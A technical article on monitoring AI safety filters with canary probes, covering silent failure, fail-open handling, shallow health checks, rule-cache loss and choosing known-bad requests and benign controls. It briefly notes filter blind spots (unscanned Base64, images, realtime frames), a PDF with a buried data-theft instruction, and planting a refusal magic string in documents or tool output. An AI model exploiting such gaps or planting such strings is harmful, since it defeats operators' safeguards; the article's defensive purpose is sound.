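# Canary probes for safety filters that keep running but stop blocking

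## What a safety filter does and what a canary probe checks

A safety filter is a service that inspects requests to an AI model, or the model's answers, and allows or blocks them. Vendors often call it a guardrail. A company might use one filter to block requests to its chatbot for weapon-making instructions and another to catch harmful text in the chatbot's answers. If a filter crashes, ordinary monitoring usually detects it within minutes. But a filter can also keep running and responding while it lets every harmful request through. A canary probe checks for this failure. A monitoring program sends the filter a request that it must block, on a schedule, and raises an alarm if the request passes.

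### One request through a filter

Suppose a user uploads a PDF and asks a chatbot to summarise it, and the PDF contains a buried instruction to reveal customer records. The filter has to extract that instruction as text before anything can judge it, and no later stage can block what extraction misses. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a filter that reads text from PDFs, Word files and slides, but does not decode Base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) or screen images inside files. For web requests, the gateway maker API7 scans the message text in formats its product recognises and falls back to the whole body when it finds no such text, but it relays the binary frames of realtime sessions without checking their content. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, makes the gap measurable in *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage*, which defines two counts, the characters the filter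 covered and the total.

Next, a rule or a detector examines the text. A rule is a phrase, pattern or web address that either matches or doesn't. A detector, usually a trained classifier, returns a score. In AWS's *Score definitions*, the score for harmful content ranges from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 and measures how strongly the text matches a category such as violence, not how sure the classifier is.

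A filter needs a threshold to turn a detector's score into a verdict. Model Armor's operators choose among "High", "Medium and above" and "Low and above" for each category. A prompt that the detector rates as medium passes under the first setting and fails under the other two. Filters that use rules instead map each list to a verdict, such as "block" for a match on one list and "write a log entry" for a match on another.

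After the filter returns a verdict, another component often has to enforce it. Google Cloud makes the calling service responsible for stopping the request. According to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, that API returns only scores, and the application sets the threshold and does the blocking. By contrast, Microsoft's *Default safety policies* describes how the Azure OpenAI service itself rejects a request above the threshold and returns an error that identifies the category.

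Filters also have trial settings that detect harmful content without blocking it. Model Armor's "Inspect only" setting logs a violation and lets the request continue. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails has a similar setting called detect mode. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives a sample detect mode record in which the filter marks violence as detected and the action as "NONE". These settings are useful before launch, but if an operator forgets to change them afterwards, the filter will keep detecting harmful content without blocking any of it.

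Blocking can fail at points other than detection. Cisco's troubleshooting advice for its own guardrail lists failures at four layers: the proxy is off or unreachable, the request does not go through the proxy, the scanner is not set up as intended, or the rules or the judging model have degraded. Any test that calls the detector directly would miss a faulty proxy or a wrong route.

### Silent failure, failing open and failing closed

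A silent failure is a state in which the filter runs and answers normally but no longer blocks what it should. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026), a catalogue of faults in the gateways that connect applications to AI providers, uses the term similarly. It calls failures loud if they produce errors, crashes or timeouts, and silent if the service returns HTTP 200 (the web's standard code for success) and passes every standard health check while the content is wrong. In one of its cases, two processes handled the same conversation at once. Each read the history, added a turn and wrote the history back, and the later write erased the earlier turn. Every request returned 200. Pandey and Singh found the fault only because they happened to be running a benchmark of how well the model kept to its persona. None of the catalogue's five entries concerns a safety filter, but a filter can fail in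 the same way.

The idea is older than AI gateways. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud and defines gray failure as a mismatch in which at least one application using a system detects that it is unhealthy, while the system's own monitor reports that it is healthy. The paper's simplest example is a server whose request-handling module is stuck while its heartbeat module, which periodically signals that the server is running, still works.

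A filter that has stopped blocking is even less likely to be noticed than that server. In one of the Azure incidents, nothing was repaired until a user reported the problem. Nobody reports a filter for letting a request through, because ordinary users expected their requests to pass and someone whose harmful request passed has no reason to complain. Huang and colleagues' scheme counts a case as no failure when neither the monitor nor the users observe a problem. A canary probe reports the failure in place of users.

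Operators also need to decide what happens when the filter doesn't return a result, for example because it timed out. A system that fails open lets the traffic through, while one that fails closed blocks it. MuleSoft's gateway, which sends prompts to Microsoft's content filter, can be set to do either. According to MuleSoft's *Azure Content Safety Policy*, the gateway returns status 403 for harmful content. When the call to the filter fails, it returns 503 only if the operator has disabled fail-open.

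Security practice leans towards failing closed. MITRE's *CWE-636*, from a widely used list of software weaknesses, treats failing open as a design flaw and warns that at the least it gives administrators a false sense of security. myctrl.tools' *SC-7(18) Fail Secure* reproduces a US federal security control that requires firewalls and similar boundary devices to fail into a secure state. *When a Commit Guard Cannot Run, It Must Block* (2026) applies the principle to a scanner for leaked passwords in code, so a required check that produces no valid verdict must stop the action. Many teams never choose deliberately between failing open and failing closed. As tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* points out, the behavior tends to result from how the error-handling code was written, and a handler that logs the error and carries on makes the filter fail open.

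A filter that fails closed can still fail silently, because the policy applies only when there is no verdict. If the filter's rule cache (its in-memory copy of the blocking rules) is empty, it promptly returns "allow" every time.

### Health endpoints, liveness and readiness

Most services have a health endpoint, an address where the service reports whether it is working, usually by returning status 200 if it is. Microsoft's *Health Endpoint Monitoring pattern* calls checking the status code the minimum and recommends also checking the response's content, since a response with status 200 can still contain errors.

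Operators generally run a filter as several replicas, identical copies that share its traffic. A platform such as Kubernetes starts these copies and polls each one. Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* defines the two checks that matter most for a running filter. If a replica fails its liveness check, the platform restarts the process. If it fails its readiness check, the platform leaves it running but stops sending it traffic. By default, Kubernetes checks every ten seconds and acts after three failures in a row. If the check is a web request, any status code from 200 to 399 counts as success, whatever the body contains. Kubernetes calls these checks "probes", but they are not canary probes, because a typical one requests a status page and contains nothing that a filter would block.

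### Why zero blocks is ambiguous

If the number of blocks drops to zero, the filter may be broken or may have received nothing harmful, so counting blocks is not a reliable alternative to a canary probe.

How much this matters depends on traffic. For a rough calculation, let λ be the number of blocks expected from a working filter in a given period. This is the number of requests, times the share that are harmful, times the share of harmful requests that the filter catches. If harmful requests arrive independently, a working filter reports zero blocks with probability e^(−λ).

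Suppose a filter receives 20,000 requests a day, one in 50,000 of them is harmful, and the filter catches 90% of those. The expected number of blocks per day, λ, is then 0.36, and the probability of a day with no blocks is about 70%, so one such day is hardly evidence of a fault. Ten in a row would be evidence, because the probability of that with a working filter is under 3%, but by then a broken filter would have been letting everything through for ten days.

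At a hundred times the traffic, λ is 36 and a day without blocks practically never happens by chance. The block rate is then a good alarm and belongs on the dashboard, as tianpan.co recommends. But the total can still hide a partial failure. If those 36 daily blocks are spread evenly over ten categories of harm and twelve replicas, each category on each replica averages only 0.3 a day. That is about as low as the small filter's rate, so days without blocks are common again. Real attacks also tend to come in bursts, which makes the quiet stretches longer than this formula implies.

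Some filters report more than a verdict. In Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult*, one field records whether any check matched, and another records whether all, some or none of the checks ran. A check can be skipped because of a server error or a permission problem, so a caller that reads only the first field can mistake a skipped check for a clean prompt. Reading both fields prevents this mistake, but it doesn't show whether a check that ran had the right rules.

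A tester can find out whether a filter still works by sending a request whose correct answer is known beforehand. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) offers a good analogy from search interfaces, where a "filter" is a search restriction such as "human genes only". When the researchers misspelled or misnamed the filter, 10 of 15 public data services returned status 200 and the complete unfiltered results, with no warning. A single response would not reveal that the filter had been ignored. The researchers therefore changed the filter's value and checked whether the number of results changed, which caught 26 of the 28 ignored filter names. A working filter has to treat different inputs differently, and a tester can check this from outside.

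### The canary probe and its benign control

A canary probe tests a safety filter by sending it a known-bad request, chosen as one that a working filter always blocks. The test also includes a benign control, a harmless request that a working filter must allow.

The control is necessary even though the concern is a filter that blocks too little, because the result of the known-bad request alone can't distinguish a working filter from one that refuses everything. The tianpan.co article opens with an outage in which the classifier timed out, the error handler turned every timeout into a refusal, and every user request failed for forty minutes. A known-bad request sent during the outage would have been refused too, and the probe would have recorded a success.

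| Known-bad request | Benign control | Most likely state of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Allowed | Blocking, at least for this kind of request |
| Allowed | Allowed | Silent failure, or failing open |
| Blocked | Blocked | Blocking everything, for instance by failing closed |
| Allowed | Blocked | Misconfigured, for instance with verdicts reversed |

Engineers have long tested other services this way. O'Reilly's *Monitoring distributed systems* defines black-box monitoring as testing externally visible behaviour as a user would see it, while white-box monitoring relies on figures the system exports about its internals. Google's *Practical Alerting from Time-Series Data* explains that Google's teams use both because internal figures cover only the requests that arrive, and engineers can write alerts only for failures they expected. Google's black-box tool, Prober, sends a request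 and can check that the response contains what it should. For systems that pass messages between programs, *Enterprise Integration Patterns* recommends periodically injecting a test message into the live system and verifying the result. A canary probe differs mainly in that the correct result is a refusal.

Two other techniques are also named after canaries. A canary deployment, or canary release, gives a new version of software to a small share of users first. SentinelOne recommends it to protect the majority if the release goes wrong. A canary token is a planted marker that reveals a leak. Nakrani gives the example of a fake record that nobody should retrieve, which triggers an alert if it surfaces. Unlike a token, which can sit untouched for years, a canary probe has to trigger a new block on every run.

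### Whether the filter blocks, and how well it recognises harm

Testing a safety filter can mean checking whether it blocks anything at all, or measuring how well it recognises harmful content. These require different tests, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the other.

Measuring recognition requires a set of labelled examples. Google Cloud advises operators to test their settings on a representative set that includes known good and known bad prompts. To estimate a catch rate of around 90% to within three percentage points at 95% confidence, a tester needs roughly 385 harmful examples. The set also has to resemble real traffic. According to tianpan.co, widely used filters wrongly block anywhere from under 1% to over 25% of harmless content, depending on the data set and category. Testers expect some misses in such a test and count them in the average.

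A canary probe needs only one known-bad request and its control, because the operator has picked a request that a working filter always blocks. If the filter misses it, the operator has reason to investigate immediately. A successful block is very little evidence about harder cases, since a filter that misses 40% of real attacks can still block the same blatant request every five minutes all year.

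The opposite mistake, taking a good test result as evidence that the filter is still working, is probably easier to make. Suppose a filter catches 95% of a test set on Monday, and on Tuesday its database login expires and it loses its rules. The 95% figure was correct on Monday and may stay on the dashboard for months while the filter blocks nothing. Canary probes are mainly for detecting this kind of failure, though an operator can also choose requests close to the blocking threshold to get some warning that a filter is gradually weakening.

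## Why the health endpoint reports a broken filter as healthy

A filter can lose its database login, and with it all its rules, while its health endpoint still reports that it is healthy. In this constructed example, a service copies blocking rules from a database into a rule cache at startup and then every five minutes, and it blocks any request that matches a rule.

### A constructed filter that loses its rules

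```
rules = []                              # the rule cache

refresh():                              # at start, then every 5 minutes
    try:
        rules = database.login(password).read("rules")
    except error:
        log("refresh failed", error)
        rules = []

check(request):
    text = request.get("prompt", "")    # "" if the field is missing
    if any(rule.matches(text) for rule in rules):
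        return "block"
    return "allow"

health():
    return 200
```

The failure could run like this:

1. At 14:00 the refresh logs in and loads 140 rules. A request that contains a forbidden phrase gets the verdict "block".
2. At 14:02 an administrator changes the database password, unaware that the filter uses it.
3. At 14:05 the database rejects the filter's login. The `except` branch catches the error, writes a log line and replaces the 140 rules with an empty list.
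4. At 14:06 someone sends the same forbidden phrase. There are no rules to try, so "any rule matches" is false and the filter returns "allow".
5. At 14:07 the platform polls the health endpoint and gets status 200.

Step 4 follows from how programming languages define "any". The condition is true only if at least one rule matches, so it is false when the list of rules is empty. Rewriting the condition as "allow if every rule fails to match" gives the same result, because "every" is true of an empty list. A filter that allows only text matching an approved pattern would instead block everything after losing its list, and its users would complain within minutes.

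Real interfaces can depend on equally small differences. Open Policy Agent, a program that makes allow-or-deny decisions for other services, can turn a policy into a database query that selects the records a user may see. According to its *REST API Reference*, a result with no query means the user may see nothing, while a result with an empty string as its query means the user may see everything, so a caller that treats the two alike will get one of them wrong.

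The constructed filter doesn't recover by itself. The refresh fails 288 times a day, and each failure adds a log line. Callers receive no errors, and response times may improve slightly because the filter has no patterns to compare. An alert on the log line would catch this fault, but only if someone had already set one up.

Step 3 requires a poorly written error handler, and those are common. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2015) investigated 198 user-reported failures in distributed systems and traced 92% of the catastrophic ones to incorrect handling of non-fatal errors. Many came from trivial mistakes, such as handlers that were empty or had "TODO" in a comment. Those systems weren't safety filters, so the percentage doesn't apply to filters, but a failed rule refresh is a typical non-fatal error.

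The unconditional 200 is realistic too. According to Mend's *List Configurations*, the health endpoint of the company's guardrail server returns 200 as long as the process is running, without checking whether the server has loaded any policies. OneTrust's AI Guard, which looks for personal data and similar content in text, returns 200 with an empty body, and OneTrust's *GET /health* recommends using that endpoint for the liveness check, the readiness check and the load balancer. Yet OneTrust's *Troubleshooting* describes a state in which the service never finds a match, even in text that should trigger one, and lists classification profiles that haven't loaded as a possible cause. It also suggests trying a known pattern, such as a phone number, which amounts to running a canary probe by hand.

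### When the filter keeps its old rules

A more careful developer would have the filter keep its last good rules when a refresh fails:

```
    except error:
        log("refresh failed", error)    # rules stay as they were
```

Now the 14:05 refresh fails as before, but the cache still holds 140 rules, so the filter keeps blocking. The only effect is that the filter gets no new rules, so if an administrator adds one at 15:00 to stop an attack in progress, the attack continues.

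Nine days later the team deploys a new version of the filter. The new process starts with an empty cache and its first refresh fails, so it allows everything from then on. Whoever investigates will probably suspect the new version first, because the password change is nine days old. Going back to the previous version won't help, because that also starts a new process with an empty cache.

The failure can also come and go. Suppose the filter has twelve replicas and the platform adds four during a busy hour. The new replicas start with no rules, while the original twelve keep theirs, so about a quarter of requests pass unchecked. The fault disappears when traffic falls and the platform removes the extra replicas.

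Saving the rules to disk helps with restarts. Open Policy Agent can save its bundles, the packages in which it downloads policies. By default, according to Open Policy Agent's *Management APIs*, it saves them in the process's working directory, so a container without permanent storage loses them when it is removed. A stricter remedy is to keep a replica out of service until its first load succeeds. Open Policy Agent's `/health?bundles` endpoint returns 500 until every configured bundle is active, so a readiness check that uses it stops traffic from reaching an empty replica.

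### Gray failure in the example

The constructed filter's failure resembles the Azure incidents that Huang and colleagues call gray failures. In their model, a system has an observer that gathers information about the system's health and a reactor that uses this information to make repairs. In a gray failure, the observer does not detect a problem that an application detects, so the reactor does nothing. In the example, the observer is the platform's health poll, the reactor is the platform's ability to restart or withdraw a replica, and the application is the chatbot that requests verdicts.

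In one Azure incident, a driver bug cut virtual machines off from the network, but the program monitoring them still received their heartbeats. Each machine passed its heartbeat to an agent on the same physical host, which forwarded it over its own working connection, so the heartbeats never used the broken path. The constructed filter has the same flaw because `health()` never reads `rules`, so nothing that happens to the rule cache can change its result.

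Adding more monitors of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. AWS's *Gray failures* describes a network fault between two data centre zones that breaks some of an application's database connections. The server platform, the load balancer, the DNS health checks and the database service all report their own part as healthy, because none of them tests the connection from the application to the database.

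Huang and colleagues describe how gray failures typically progress from a hidden fault, through a stage that only users notice, to a complete breakdown that the monitor also detects. A memory leak, for instance, eventually causes a crash. For the filter that keeps its old rules, the rejected login is the hidden fault and the restart begins the second stage. But an empty rule list never causes a crash, so the third stage may never come. The chatbot doesn't detect the failure either, because it still receives a well-formed "allow" from the filter.

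Huang and colleagues consider it infeasible for a system to measure everything its applications observe, and suggest approximating their view, for example by having servers send test traffic to one another. Lou, Huang and Smith (2020) develop a similar idea in *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software*, a study of 100 failures in which a program kept running but lost some of its functions. They argue that a check has to run the same code as the real work, with carefully chosen input. They also describe an incident that had puzzled them in ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates distributed programs. The server still answered the status query "RUOK" with "IMOK" while clients' attempts to write data timed out.

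They then built a tool that extracts risky operations from a program and runs them periodically as checks. These checks detected 20 of 22 reproduced failures, while the best hand-written detector caught 11. However, the tool mostly looks for operations that hang or raise errors. Of the 100 failures in the study, 15% were silent, and they concluded that detecting those requires a detailed specification of correct results. For a safety filter, a known-bad request provides a very small specification, which is that the filter must block that text.

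### What each level of check detects

A health check can test much more than an endpoint that always returns HTTP 200. The table compares six levels of health check in the constructed filter, after the next refresh has run. The login check uses the filter's own password, and the count and version checks read the rule cache. All rows except the last use the first version of the code, which empties the cache after an error.

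| Fault | Process alive | Database reachable | Login valid | Rule count above zero | Expected version loaded | Known-bad request blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database server down | pass | **fail** | **fail** | **fail** | **fail** | **fail** |
| Password changed | pass | pass | **fail** | **fail** | **fail** | **fail** |
| Rules table emptied by mistake | pass | pass | pass | **fail** | **fail** | **fail** |
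| Three test rules loaded in place of the real ones | pass | pass | pass | pass | **fail** | **fail** |
| Filter reads the wrong field of each request | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | **fail** |
| Password changed, old rules kept | pass | pass | **fail** | pass | pass | pass |

A health check that only confirms the process is alive misses any filter that keeps running but stops blocking. In an AWS demonstration, the user points a web service at a database table that doesn't exist. The service can no longer fetch its data, but all its servers report healthy because their health checks always return success.

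A database check adds little if it only opens a network connection, since that doesn't require a password. Even a check that logs in can pass after the password has changed if it reuses an old connection, because many databases verify the password only when a connection opens. The check has to log in again each time, with the same credentials that the refresh uses.

A valid login still doesn't guarantee that there are any rules to read. GOV.UK, the British government's website, checks for this in Bouncer, its service that answers requests for older government sites that have moved. *Pingdom Bouncer canary check* describes a special address on Bouncer that the monitoring service Pingdom calls. On each call, Bouncer queries all five database tables it needs to answer visitors. The call fails if the database rejects the login, if Bouncer lacks permission to read a table, or if any table is empty.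 Because Pingdom uses the public address, the call also fails if the network services in front of Bouncer fail.

In the constructed filter, this kind of check would catch the changed password and the emptied table. It would miss a table that a faulty script had cut from 140 rules to one, because that table isn't empty. It would also miss faults between the table and the cache, such as a format change that makes the loader discard every row, leaving 140 rules in the table and none in the cache. A missed fault in Bouncer would soon bring complaints, because empty tables give visitors error pages (an empty `mappings` table produces a 404 for most requests), whereas a filter with no rules returns "allow".

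Counting the rules in the cache instead of the table avoids errors when the two differ, but the count doesn't show which rules are cached or what they do. Mend's documentation gives an example with three policies, one of which, "permissive", only raises alerts. All three appear in the server's list of policies, so counting them doesn't show whether the policy in use blocks anything.

At the next level, the check compares the loaded version with the expected one. Open Policy Agent has several health checks that seem to do this but can pass without the expected version loaded. Plain `/health` runs a simple built-in query, which tests the engine without the operator's policies. `/health?bundles` covers only the first activation of each bundle, so if later downloads fail, the agent can go on returning 200 for months with outdated policies. `plugins_ready`, a value for custom health checks, likewise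 stays true until the process ends once it has become true.

An operator has to use Open Policy Agent's status interface to find out which version is active. The interface gives the revision of each bundle and the times of its last successful download and activation. According to Open Policy Agent's *Status*, the reports the agent sends to a monitoring server also include the error if a download or activation fails. A caller can request the revision with a decision, so a canary probe could read the verdict and the version from the same response. For a home-made filter, a hash computed from the rules in the cache is safer than a version number stored beside them, because the number can load correctly when the rules don't.

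A policy check may also check the wrong policy. Lakera's *Check policy configuration health* describes an endpoint that validates a project's guardrail configuration. If the caller leaves out the project ID, the endpoint returns the result for Lakera's default policy.

The wrong-field fault passes all these checks. Suppose an update to the chatbot moves the user's text from the field `prompt` to a list called `messages`. The filter finds no `prompt`, substitutes an empty string and checks that string against its 140 correct rules. The process, database, login, rule count and version are all in order. The checks would also pass if a rule matched but the match never reached the code that blocks requests. A known-bad request exposes both faults if it uses the chatbot's current format.

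Sending a real request won't reveal a broken filter if the request is harmless. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway to many AI models, can test each model by sending it a real request, but the default prompt in LiteLLM's *Health Checks* is "test from litellm", which a working filter and an empty one would both allow. A call that covers all models returns 200 even if all are unhealthy, so the monitor has to read the response body. It also has to read the body with a guardrail wrapper from TrueFoundry, which returns 200 whether it allows or blocks and puts the verdict in the body.

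Even a known-bad request tests only one example. *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures* (Lou, Parikesit and colleagues, 2025) converts developers' existing tests into checks for live systems, which caught 15 of 20 reproduced silent failures. Rerunning the tests themselves in production is not enough, as one ZooKeeper failure in the paper shows. Some temporary records outlived the sessions that had created them. An existing test checked for this, but only with a record called "/stest", and the bug had affected others. Similarly, a filter that has lost 139 of its 140 rules will pass a canary probe if the remaining rule matches the known-bad request.

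In the table's last row, the canary probe passes but the shallower login check fails. The filter still blocks the known-bad request because it has kept its old rules, and only the login check shows that the next restart will disable it. Huang and colleagues call this the good kind of mismatch, in which the monitor detects a fault before it harms any user. Catching such faults early is a good reason to keep the login check after adding a canary probe.

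### What deeper checks cost

An operator who wants the login check might put a database query into the health endpoint. A bug report about LiteLLM in Pandey and Singh's *FailureAtlas* shows how this can cause outages. Gateways like LiteLLM run on an event loop, a single thread that serves many requests by switching to another whenever one has to wait. The health endpoint's query was synchronous, so it held the thread until the database replied. Meanwhile no other request could make progress, and timeouts spread through the application. Since platforms repeat health checks about every ten seconds, this caused a series of short outages. Pandey and Singh recommend a database driver that releases the thread while it waits, or a separate thread for the query.

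Taking the query out of the endpoint doesn't fully protect it. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a database outage that made the liveness address time out even though that address never touches the database. The code meant to reconnect to the database waited synchronously for an old helper process to exit, typically for 30 to 120 seconds, which froze the event loop that the liveness address also used. Kubernetes received no answer, so it killed gateways that should have survived the outage. The developers had put a time limit on the call, but the limit depended on the same loop and never took effect. In their reproduction, the slowest liveness response took ten seconds before the repair and about 53 milliseconds after it.

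Deep health checks can also cause a platform to replace every server at once. Haken's *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing*, which sets out AWS's guidance, defines a shallow check as one that examines only the server itself, including whether its software behaves correctly. A deep check also tests outside dependencies such as a database. In Haken's example, a fifth of database queries from one zone time out, and a deep check detects this so that the load balancer can steer traffic to other zones. But if the database itself has a brief problem, every server fails the deep check, and a platform that replaces unhealthy servers would replace them all, which can take much longer than the original problem. Haken therefore advises using deep checks to direct traffic but never to trigger replacement. If a filter has kept its old rules, replacing its servers would also destroy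 the last good copies.

When every server fails its health check, AWS's load balancer sends traffic to all of them, on the assumption that a possibly broken server is better than none. In the first version of the constructed filter, all replicas lose their rules within the same five minutes. Even if an empty cache made them fail the load balancer's check, requests would still reach them and go unblocked.

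The filter can get most of the benefit of a login check without extra queries. The refresh already logs in every five minutes, so it can record the time of its last success and a count and hash of the rules it loaded, and a status page can show these from memory. With twelve replicas and two kinds of check every ten seconds, a query on each check would add 144 queries a minute. An operator could set an alarm for when the last success is more than fifteen minutes old, about three failed refreshes, without making the liveness check depend on it.

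Testing a filter like this one with a known-bad request also takes little compute. The test is shallow in Haken's sense, because the filter only makes one pass over 140 patterns in its own memory. It takes more compute if the filter calls a large model for each verdict, and Huang and colleagues warn that overly active probing can burden a system that is already struggling.

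## Choosing the known-bad request and the expected answer

The text of the known-bad request determines which parts of a filter a canary probe tests. The request can be a reserved test string, which is a fixed string that the filter's maker has agreed to treat as harmful. It can also be a marker, which is a string that the operator invents and blocks with a dedicated test rule, or a realistic harmful request that the filter's ordinary rules or detector should catch.

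### Reserved test strings

Antivirus software has had a string reserved for testing since the early 1990s. The EICAR test file, named after the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research, is a small, harmless program made of 68 printable characters. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares testing with real viruses to setting fire to an office bin to check the smoke detector. According to *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), a guide from the industry testing body AMTSO, the file's creators wanted something a helpdesk operator could read out over the telephone, so that a customer could type it in and check whether the antivirus program reacted.

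AMTSO accepts detection of the EICAR test file as evidence that a scanner is installed and "awake", but not that it is configured properly or detects any real virus. A scanner doesn't need a virus database to detect the file. In AMTSO's outline of the algorithm, the scanner checks that the file starts with the exact 68-character test string, is no longer than 128 bytes and has only whitespace after the string.

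The constructed filter that lost its rules would have the same weakness if its developer added support for a reserved string:

```
check(request):
    text = request.get("prompt", "")
    if TEST_STRING in text:             # special handling
        return "block"
    if any(rule.matches(text) for rule in rules):
        return "block"
    return "allow"
```

When its rule cache is empty, this filter blocks the test string and allows everything else. A canary probe that sent only that string would report success throughout the failure.

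Some spam filters work this way, using a reserved string called GTUBE, the Generic Test for Unsolicited Bulk Email. In *The GTUBE*, Apache SpamAssassin asks developers of spam filters to add a rule for it. The spam filter Rspamd checks for the string separately from its ordinary rules. Kletschke (2024) posted a log of such a check to a mailing list in *Skip spam check for authenticated (SASL) users howto with postfix?*. In that log, Rspamd found the string, set the verdict to "reject" as a "pre-result" and scanned none of its 175 regular expressions (text patterns), so the verdict didn't depend on any of them.

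Kletschke wanted to know whether mail from logged-in users skipped the spam check. Kletschke couldn't use the GTUBE test string to check this, because Rspamd looks for it unconditionally by default, and concluded that the test would need some other spam. In *How to deliver spam anyway?*, another Rspamd user had set Rspamd to mark spam instead of rejecting it. Rspamd still rejected GTUBE, which suggests that the string also bypasses the step that turns a score into an action.

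An AI model has had a reserved string too. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave developers a long string that made the API return a refusal, so they could test how their applications handle refusals. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* explains that these include answers that break off partway without a message. A refusal of that string was not evidence that Anthropic's classifiers would catch a harmful prompt.

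Anyone can use a published string. Frichette describes how an attacker could plant Anthropic's string in a document or a tool's output and force refusals until the application removed it from the conversation. In *Blocking Claude*, the blogger aphyr describes putting it on every page of a blog to keep the model away. The maker can also withdraw a string, and Frichette reports that this one no longer worked by May 2026. A canary probe that relied on it would then have started reporting misses even if the classifiers were working.

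Reserved strings are still useful for testing text extraction. EICAR offers its test file inside a zip archive, and inside a second archive containing the first, so users can see how deeply a scanner unpacks files. Similarly, an operator whose filter reads PDFs could put a test string in a PDF to check that the filter extracts the text.

### Markers with a dedicated test rule

To make a marker, the operator generates a string, say 30 random letters, and writes a rule that blocks it. The rule goes in the same database as the real rules, and in the constructed filter it would be rule 141. When a failed refresh empties the cache, the marker's rule disappears with the others, so the filter allows the marker and the canary probe reports a miss.

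SpamAssassin's rules file contains an ordinary message-body rule for GTUBE, so the string tests rule loading in SpamAssassin but not in Rspamd. Before relying on any test string, an operator should find out how the filter recognises it.

The test rule has to share its table, format and loader with the real rules, because a rule in its own file can load when the others don't. Even then, the filter will block the marker if the other 140 rules are gone. A pattern rule also bypasses the classifier, so the filter can block the marker even when the classifier has stopped working.

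Markers can show that the rules are recent, which other kinds of content can't easily do. Suppose a script with its own database login replaces the marker and its rule every midnight, and the canary probe switches to the new marker ten minutes later, after at least one refresh. A filter that kept its old rules after a password change would still block yesterday's marker but not today's. The operator would find out that night, instead of nine days later when a restart emptied the cache.

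### Realistic harmful requests

Only a realistic request tests the rules or the detector that protect users. The table shows what each kind of content exercises.

| Stage of the filter | Reserved string with special handling | Marker with its own rule | Realistic harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting the text | tested | tested | tested |
| Loading the rules | skipped | tested, if stored with the real rules | tested, if a rule has to match |
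| Matching a real rule or running the detector | skipped | skipped | tested, for one rule or category |
| Comparing a score with the threshold | skipped | usually skipped | tested, if the detector gives a score |
| Enforcing the verdict | tested | tested | tested |

The request needs careful selection because a healthy filter misses some harmful content. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, Meta's classifier for harmful content, on a curated set of 60 actions that an AI agent might take, such as sending an email or moving money. The classifier flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the permitted actions. It flagged only 54% of attack instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents. The curated set contains no chat prompts, so a chatbot's filter will have different rates.

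A working filter that blocks 85% of harmful requests has a 15% chance of allowing one picked at random. If the operator sends that same request every time, the canary probe may fail from its first day. Picking a new one every five minutes would produce about 43 false alarms a day. If the benign control is also chosen at random, the filter allows 91% of benign requests, and the two kinds of error are independent, only about 77% of pairs (0.85 × 0.91) would give the right result on a healthy filter.

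The known-bad request should score far above the blocking threshold. GTUBE, a test string for spam filters, is an extreme example. Apache SpamAssassin's list of tests gives it a default score of 1,000, and Debian's copy of the manual page gives the default spam threshold as 5. No plausible change to the other rules would bring a message containing GTUBE below that threshold.

For a detector that returns scores, an operator could select the request like this:

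1. Write about twenty blatant requests for each category of harm.
2. Send each one several times to a filter that is known to work, in the exact form that the canary probe will use, and record the scores.
3. Change the wording slightly, add a sentence before or after, and record the scores again.
4. Keep the requests whose lowest score is well above the threshold.

Llama Guard returns only "safe" or "unsafe" in Ray's setup, so the operator has no score to record. The operator can instead test variations of each request and keep the requests for which the filter blocks every variation. Repeating identical text adds little if the filter always gives the same result for the same input. If its results vary, 300 blocks in 300 trials rule out only a miss rate above about 1%, at 95% confidence.

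A large margin between the known-bad request's score and the blocking threshold prevents false alarms, but it also hides moderate weakening of the detector. Suppose an application uses AWS's 0-to-1 scale and blocks at 0.6 or above, and the operator picks a request that scores 1.0. If an update to the detector then lowers every score by 0.4, the known-bad request scores 0.6 and the application still blocks it. The canary probe continues to succeed, while real attacks that used to score 0.6 or 0.8 get through.

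Recording the score on every run takes no extra work and would have shown the drop from 1.0 to 0.6. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a system that looked for fault conditions in sensor data. One detector was still firing, but by a margin of only 0.000177 percentage points, and only because of a rounding artefact. The verdict alone did not distinguish it from a detector with a wide margin.

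### The benign control

Any harmless text that scores far below the threshold can serve as a control to expose a filter that blocks everything. The control is more informative if it matches the known-bad request in everything except the harmful part, including length, format, account and route. If the known-bad request is a PDF, the control should be one too. If it is a sentence containing a random marker string, the control can be the same sentence with a different random string.

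Ray used matched pairs to test whether AI judges consider who gave an instruction. The two versions in each of the 123 pairs had the same action and instruction, but the instruction came from the user in one and from untrusted tool output in the other. The smallest judge gave both versions the same score in every pair, so it wasn't using the source. A larger one scored the unauthorised tool-output version higher in 116 pairs. A canary probe's matched pair works the same way, since a difference in verdict can only come from the part of the text that differs.

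The filter might wrongly block a control that is too close to the harmful request, such as a question about the history of a poison paired with a request to make it. The operator should screen controls in the same way as known-bad requests and keep only those with very low scores.

The control also needs its own conversation. Anthropic warns that if an application continues after a refusal without resetting the context, it will get further refusals. If the probe sent the control right after the known-bad request in the same conversation, a working filter could appear to be blocking everything.

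### Specifying the expected answer

Fiddler sells a guardrail that checks for personal data and for secrets such as passwords, and it can run behind the LiteLLM gateway. The quick start in Fiddler's *LiteLLM Guardrails* ends with a manual canary probe, much like the phone-number test that OneTrust suggests. The operator sends a chat message that contains a made-up API key. The key suits the test because it has the format that the secrets detector looks for but gives access to nothing. The operator does this once and reads the result, but automating the test requires an expected answer precise enough for a program to check.

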